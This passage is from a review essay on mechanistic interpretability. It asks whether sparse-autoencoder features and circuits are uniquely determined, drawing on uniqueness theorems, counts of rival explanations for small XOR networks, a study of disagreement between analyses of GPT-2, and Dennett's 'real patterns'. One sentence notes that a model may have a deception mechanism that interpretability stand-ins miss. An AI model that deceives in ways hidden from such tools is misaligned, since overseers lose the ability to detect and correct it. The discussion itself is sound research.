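Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive the classical result from a more general theorem. A sparse dictionary is unique up to order and scale if its spark is more than twice the number of active units and every combination occurs. They point out that ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee because they do not constrain the spark, although researchers can check a trained SAE afterwards. They also cover dense data. If the strengths are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, any rotation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the original directions cannot be recovered from any amount of data.

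The results differ most in which features must occur together or apart.

| Result | What must occur in the data | Can a child always need its parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Squires and Ravikumar | Every combination of features | No |
| Peng and colleagues, exact dictionaries | Every combination of K atoms | No |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | For each feature, combinations that share nothing else | No |
| Nelson and colleagues | For each latent, two inputs that share only that latent | No |
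| Peng and colleagues, recovery principle | Each atom sometimes without any given other | No |
| Peng and colleagues, hierarchies | Each parent with either of two children, and without any other given parent | Yes |

Two features that always occur together violate every condition in the table. If their strengths vary separately, the data can still determine the plane they span, by the same reasoning as in the corner-of-the-room example. But the data can't determine the two features' directions within that plane. As with Dorrell's hierarchies, whether features always occur together depends partly on the text, so activations from a narrow collection of text may not show a distinction that the network makes.

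A concept with several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, makes uniqueness harder to establish however we describe it. If its atoms are the two coordinates of the plane, they are nearly always active together. If each day has its own atom, seven directions lie in one plane, so any three are linearly dependent and the spark is at most 3, which is too low to guarantee uniqueness for inputs with two or more active atoms. Nelson and colleagues' version can allow separate days, because two inputs with one day each involve only two of the seven directions. It helps less with a continuous quantity such as age, where any limited set of latents leaves some error and many different sets may fit about equally well.

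Peng and colleagues reply that such shapes are compatible with atoms. They selected 12 latents related to months and recorded how active each was on the 366 dates of the year. These activations alone, without the latents' directions, reproduced a ring, and the activations of eight colour latents reproduced the arrangement of colours. So a ring can arise from atoms that are active in overlapping groups. But they picked the latents by inspection, and the same ring could come from a two-dimensional feature that the SAE has split into 12 latents.

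## Is a catalogue of primitives well defined?

If a network met the conditions of one of the uniqueness theorems, every good SAE would find the same directions in it. Anyone cataloguing its primitives would still have to decide when two units count as the same entry, how finely to divide them, and what the list must cover to be complete.

### What a catalogue has to specify

Researchers don't always agree on what kind of thing they are counting. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an item in an SAE's dictionary or a node in a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out a second ambiguity. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the part of a system that carries information, from the content, which is what the information is about.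 Two networks might represent the Golden Gate Bridge with different directions. A catalogue of contents would then list the bridge once, while a catalogue of vehicles would list both directions.

The usual rule for matching vehicles, a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, doesn't sort them into entries. For example, three latents could lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The first and second match, with a similarity of 0.77, and so do the second and third. But the first and third have a similarity of only 0.17. If matching latents share an entry, the first and third must share one even though they don't match.

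Whether a list of primitives is complete depends on what it is for. A list that is enough to rebuild the activations may not be enough to reproduce the network's outputs or predict the effects of interventions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this matters for safety because SAEs and similar tools are stand-ins for the original model. The model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in, and the stand-in may contain features that the model lacks.

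A catalogue also has to work as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations of single inputs to combine. If one set of weight pieces explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. They are unsure whether their own decomposition is robust enough for this.

The table compares how much each kind of unit leaves to the researcher.

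| | What fixes the unit | What the researcher chooses | How the count changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | The architecture | How to measure and describe each head's role | Always 144 in GPT-2 Small, though a trained replacement can have thousands of smaller units per layer |
| Neurons | The architecture, including the nonlinear function | Whether to separate positive and negative activations, and which weak activations to ignore | Always 36,864 in GPT-2 Small, or twice that if each sign counts as a unit |
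| SAE latents | Training on activations | Text, layer, type of SAE, dictionary size, sparsity and seed | Largely follows the dictionary size, which ran from 768 to 98,304 at one layer of GPT-2 Small |
| Parameter subcomponents | Training on weights and outputs | Text, rank, penalties, removal tests, cutoff and seed | Stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold, but depends on the penalties and the cutoff |

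Anyone who lists a network's heads and neurons, the first two rows, will get the same list. But that list contains only labels, such as "head 5.1". An explanation must also say what each unit does and which units work together, and several descriptions may fit equally well.

### When researchers can check every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations. Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

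They first looked for circuits by trying every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 smaller networks that still got every answer right.

For each circuit, they then tried to describe every neuron as a logic gate. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), for example, outputs 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 for (1,1). It computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". The descriptions of the neurons in a circuit also have to fit together, which rules out some combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 valid descriptions each, and 45,543 in total.

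A second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. One algorithm for XOR is "OR and not AND". On the input (0,1), OR is 1 and AND is 0, so the answer is 1. If we replace the value of AND with 1, its value on (1,1), the algorithm's answer becomes 0. So if a group of neurons carries AND, copying its activations from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,1) should also change the network's answer to 0.

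Méloux and colleagues counted 56 algorithms for XOR and tested two of them. They found 159 ways to match these two algorithms to neurons so that every swap had the predicted effect, including at least one for each algorithm. All 159 use the same neurons, so identifying the neurons did not determine the mechanism.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and other sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had only one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. The counts for the first strategy are lower bounds, because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

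Part of the problem may be that a network with one easy task has a lot of unused capacity. When a network had to compute several gates at once, it had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates. A language model has to learn a vast number of tasks, so it may have less unused capacity. However, a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these gives a working circuit for the whole network when joined to the complete earlier layers.

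These counts also treat two circuits as separate explanations even if they differ by only one unnecessary connection. Getting every XOR answer right is a weak requirement when there are only four possible inputs, and a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be what the intact network relies on. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it has one more node.

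### Two analysts, one model

Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but researchers can check whether reasonable analyses agree. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. An explanation in that documentation is of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would have given a different one.

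The study varied seven choices, including how to score connections between parts of the model, what to replace removed activations with, and how to measure a circuit's success. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were most involved (early, middle or late) and how many parts the circuit used.

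Two analyses reached different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of analyses, attributed the behaviour to many parts, mostly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts, mostly in late layers. When the analyses used the same measure of success, they still disagreed 59.4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the analyses revealed something about the model, but not enough to determine which layers matter.

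The circuits might still be different versions of one mechanism. If so, they should get the same prompts right and wrong. Mahale tested this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Given how often each was right, they would have agreed on about 59.7% by chance, so κ was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

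This result is weaker than it sounds, because many of the circuits hardly did the task. In a third of the analyses, the circuit had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two names, so there is no reason to expect them to agree with each other. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Two circuits that each fail on a random 5% of prompts would agree on 90.5%, so the largest circuits made their rare errors mostly on different prompts, but for most purposes they did the same thing. The study also covers only one model and one task.

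### One true list, or one for each purpose

On the strongest view, a network has a single correct list of primitives. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they refer to real entities in the model. This is a realist view, but it allows more than one correct list, just as an animal really has both organs and cells. The atomic theory does imply a single list, but only under conditions that nobody has shown real language models to meet.

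Williams and colleagues call the stronger claim the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and argue against taking it for granted. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the only correct one. Researchers can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step or, one level down, as a process in which ion channels open and close, depending on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a way of splitting a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

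Different levels can explain why one SAE has a single latent for base64 and a larger one has three, but not why two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data for the same purpose, have different latents. Differences of purpose or level also can't explain the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because their study kept both the goal and the way of simplifying the network fixed.

A list relative to a method is also well defined only if the method determines the list. For a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the full training recipe apart from the random seed determines about half of the latents. Fixing the seed as well would determine all of them, but only because running the same program twice gives the same result.

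Mahale suggests a better documentation standard, in which analysts publish the range of settings they consider defensible and the rule that turns results into claims, then report what share of settings gives the most common claim. A regulator could accept the claim if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. With α at 20%, none of the statements about GPT-2 passed. The highest share was 72.9%, for a statement with only two possible versions.

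A catalogue could list the share of seeds and settings in which each entry appears, so readers could see which entries depend on a particular run. Someone would still have to decide which settings are defensible, and an entry might appear in every run just because all the methods share a bias.

### Listing classes instead of units

If many units are versions of the same thing, a catalogue could list that thing once. This works well for exact rewritings. All rescaled versions of a neuron can share an entry, and so can all pairs of query and key matrices with the same product. Sameness is then transitive, because one rewriting followed by another is also a rewriting.

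Where latents from different runs span the same plane, as they can for the days of the week, a catalogue could list the plane instead of the individual directions. But subspaces from real training runs never match exactly, so researchers need a threshold for "close enough", which brings back the problem of the three latents at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. They also have to limit how many dimensions an entry may have, because a single entry with enough dimensions would cover the whole activation space.

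Another option is to group circuits by what they do. All 85 XOR circuits would then share one entry, "computes XOR". That entry is stable, but it only repeats what the researchers trained the network to do. We could also require circuits in the same class to respond the same way to interventions on their parts. We would then learn more about the mechanism, but the class would split into many smaller ones. In GPT-2, even grouping by outputs may not produce a single class, given how differently the smaller circuits behaved.

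### Keeping coarse and fine units together

A hierarchy could list "punctuation" with "comma" and "period" underneath it, so researchers would not have to choose between the small dictionary and the large one. This fits the biological view of mechanisms as containing other mechanisms. But the hierarchy needs a rule for when a coarse unit properly summarizes finer ones and is not just a convenient label.

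The consistency test that Méloux and colleagues used for logic gates provides one. Let τ translate a detailed state of the network into a coarse one. The coarse description is consistent if

τ(next detailed state) = next coarse state, computed from τ(current detailed state)

In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the coarse description.

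Suppose a later layer promotes a capital letter after a period or a question mark, but not after a comma. To predict what that layer will do, a coarse description has to record whether the punctuation ends a sentence, not just that punctuation is present. Under this rule, a coarse unit is justified because later layers treat its members alike, not because its members have similar directions or tend to occur in the same texts.

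The rule also helps decide which combinations to include. A catalogue of every combination would be enormous, since 20 independent properties have more than a million combinations of two or more. Under the rule, the catalogue would include "blue square" only if some later part of the network responds to the combination itself. Because that entry would have two parents, "blue" and "square", the catalogue can't be a tree, in which each entry has at most one parent.

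Bushnaq and colleagues suggest ordering units by importance instead of generality. A trained function would predict, for each weight piece on each input, how accurate a description must be before it has to include that piece. The same decomposition would then give a short, rough description using only the most important pieces, and longer, more accurate ones as needed. They have not built this yet. This ordering would remove the need to choose a level of detail in advance, but it takes the pieces as given, so it can't be used to choose between two runs that found different pieces. The consistency test can't always be used to make that choice either, since thousands of descriptions of the XOR network passed it.

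### The shortest faithful description

We can use description length to choose among lists that are equally faithful to the network. We add the bits needed to write down the units to the bits needed to describe every input in terms of them, and prefer the list with the smallest total. With a long list of highly specific units, each input takes few bits to describe, but the list itself takes many bits to write down.

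The result depends on the code. In the example of three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common and the strengths are fixed. With six latents, the most efficient description of an input gives its colour and then its shape, which takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, or about 3.17 bits. With nine latents, it gives the combination, which takes log₂ 9, also about 3.17 bits. Both lists need the same number of bits for every input, but six directions take fewer bits to write down than nine, so the list of six gives the shorter total description.

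Now suppose the code records separately whether each latent is on, as in the description-length method for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. Each of the six latents is on a third of the time and takes about 0.92 bits, for a total of 5.51. Each of the nine is on a ninth of the time and takes about 0.50 bits, for a total of 4.53. The longer list now saves almost one bit per input, and with enough inputs this outweighs the bits needed to describe three extra directions. The preferred list changes even though the activations are the same, because the second code can't use the fact that exactly one colour is present.

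Algorithmic information theory limits how much the choice of programming language matters, but only for the shortest possible program, which no general procedure can find. Suñé and Martínez note in *Real patterns and indispensability* that changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for a dataset by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the dataset. The simple codes that researchers actually use have no such guarantee.

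Researchers must also decide what to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that SAEs look for short descriptions of activations, while their own method looks for short descriptions of the weights needed on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, which can differ from a short description of the activations. For example, if a network has a separate neuron for each pairing of three colours with three shapes, six directions may still be the shortest description of the activations those neurons take as input, but a description of the computation has to include all nine neurons. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is, and they regard their penalties as stand-ins for one.

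"Faithful" also has no single meaning. Leaving out circuits that contribute only a little noise makes a description much shorter and slightly less accurate, so someone has to decide how much error to accept for each bit saved. Using description length can make these choices explicit, but it doesn't settle them.

### Can a unit depend on a description and still be real?

Most of these answers make a catalogue depend partly on the researcher. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that this kind of dependence doesn't by itself make something just a useful fiction. He was asking whether people really have beliefs, but he began with simpler cases.

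For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five vertical bars, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are flipped, we can describe the bars with a short rule and list the exceptions in about 90 bits.

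His second case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one step along the diagonal every four turns. No cell moves, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can often predict the grid without calculating each cell. The glider exists only at a coarser level of description, but the predictions are good because that description fits how the grid actually behaves.

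On this view, a small dictionary with one base64 latent and a larger one with three could both describe real patterns in the same activations. Dennett goes further, holding that two people could divide the same data into pattern and noise in conflicting ways and both predict well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies his idea to language models, arguing that grammatical structure can be real in a network that has no dedicated circuit for it. The paper also expresses doubt that interpretability will give clear answers about which algorithms are the real ones.

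The main objection is that this view lets in too much. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that any dataset E equals any pattern we like plus a remainder:

E = A + (E − A) = B + (E − B)

Scientists often describe the same data with several patterns. Measurements of sea level, for example, contain a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, large hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides and currents. But we can also write data as an arbitrary pattern plus a remainder. In a network, any activation is some amount of a random direction plus whatever is left over.

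McAllister argues that neither short descriptions nor good predictions can separate the real patterns from the rest. How much a pattern compresses a dataset depends on what else is in the data, so a change in the noise can make a spurious pattern compress it more than a pattern with a real cause does. Whether a pattern predicts well depends on how much error we accept, and a threshold we choose can't determine what exists. McAllister concludes that if any patterns are real, all of them are. A catalogue of real patterns would then have to include every random direction.

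One reply is to remove redundant patterns. Suñé and Martínez call a pattern Q dispensable if some simpler pattern P already contains everything that Q tells us about the data D:

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

Here K(P) is the length of the shortest program that produces P, and K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces D when given P. This rule excludes any P that combines a genuine pattern with random noise, because the pattern alone is just as useful for producing D.

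It is less useful for choosing between rival units. We can work out any one of the directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square" from the other two, but no single direction contains the information in another, so all three stay on the list. Suñé and Martínez also acknowledge that one can make any pattern count as real by building an artificial dataset around it, so they require data from the world. Activations only partly meet this requirement, since the researcher chooses the text that produces them.

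A stronger reply is that researchers can also intervene on a network, whereas McAllister's argument is about what we can infer from recorded data. Dennett notes that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but their patterns don't predict well enough to make money from betting on them. He treats a pattern that predicts well as a causal power, which we can test by changing it and seeing what else changes. We can reproduce an activation perfectly with a random direction plus a remainder, but we can't tell from this what will happen if we change the activation along that direction. By contrast, Vigouroux and Sharkey correctly predicted how their edit to a few weight pieces would change the model's completions.

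Interventions produce data too, so McAllister could reply that someone still has to decide how accurate a prediction must be. Comparing units with random controls makes that decision less arbitrary, because a unit then has to predict better than the controls instead of reaching a fixed score. The comparison also excludes most of the arbitrary directions that the equation allows.

However, the 159 matches in the XOR network all passed a causal test perfectly. Causal tests can rule out many candidates and still leave more than one. A language model allows far more interventions than a network with four possible inputs, so further experiments may separate explanations that have performed equally well so far. If two explanations predicted the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment could distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian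 versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.
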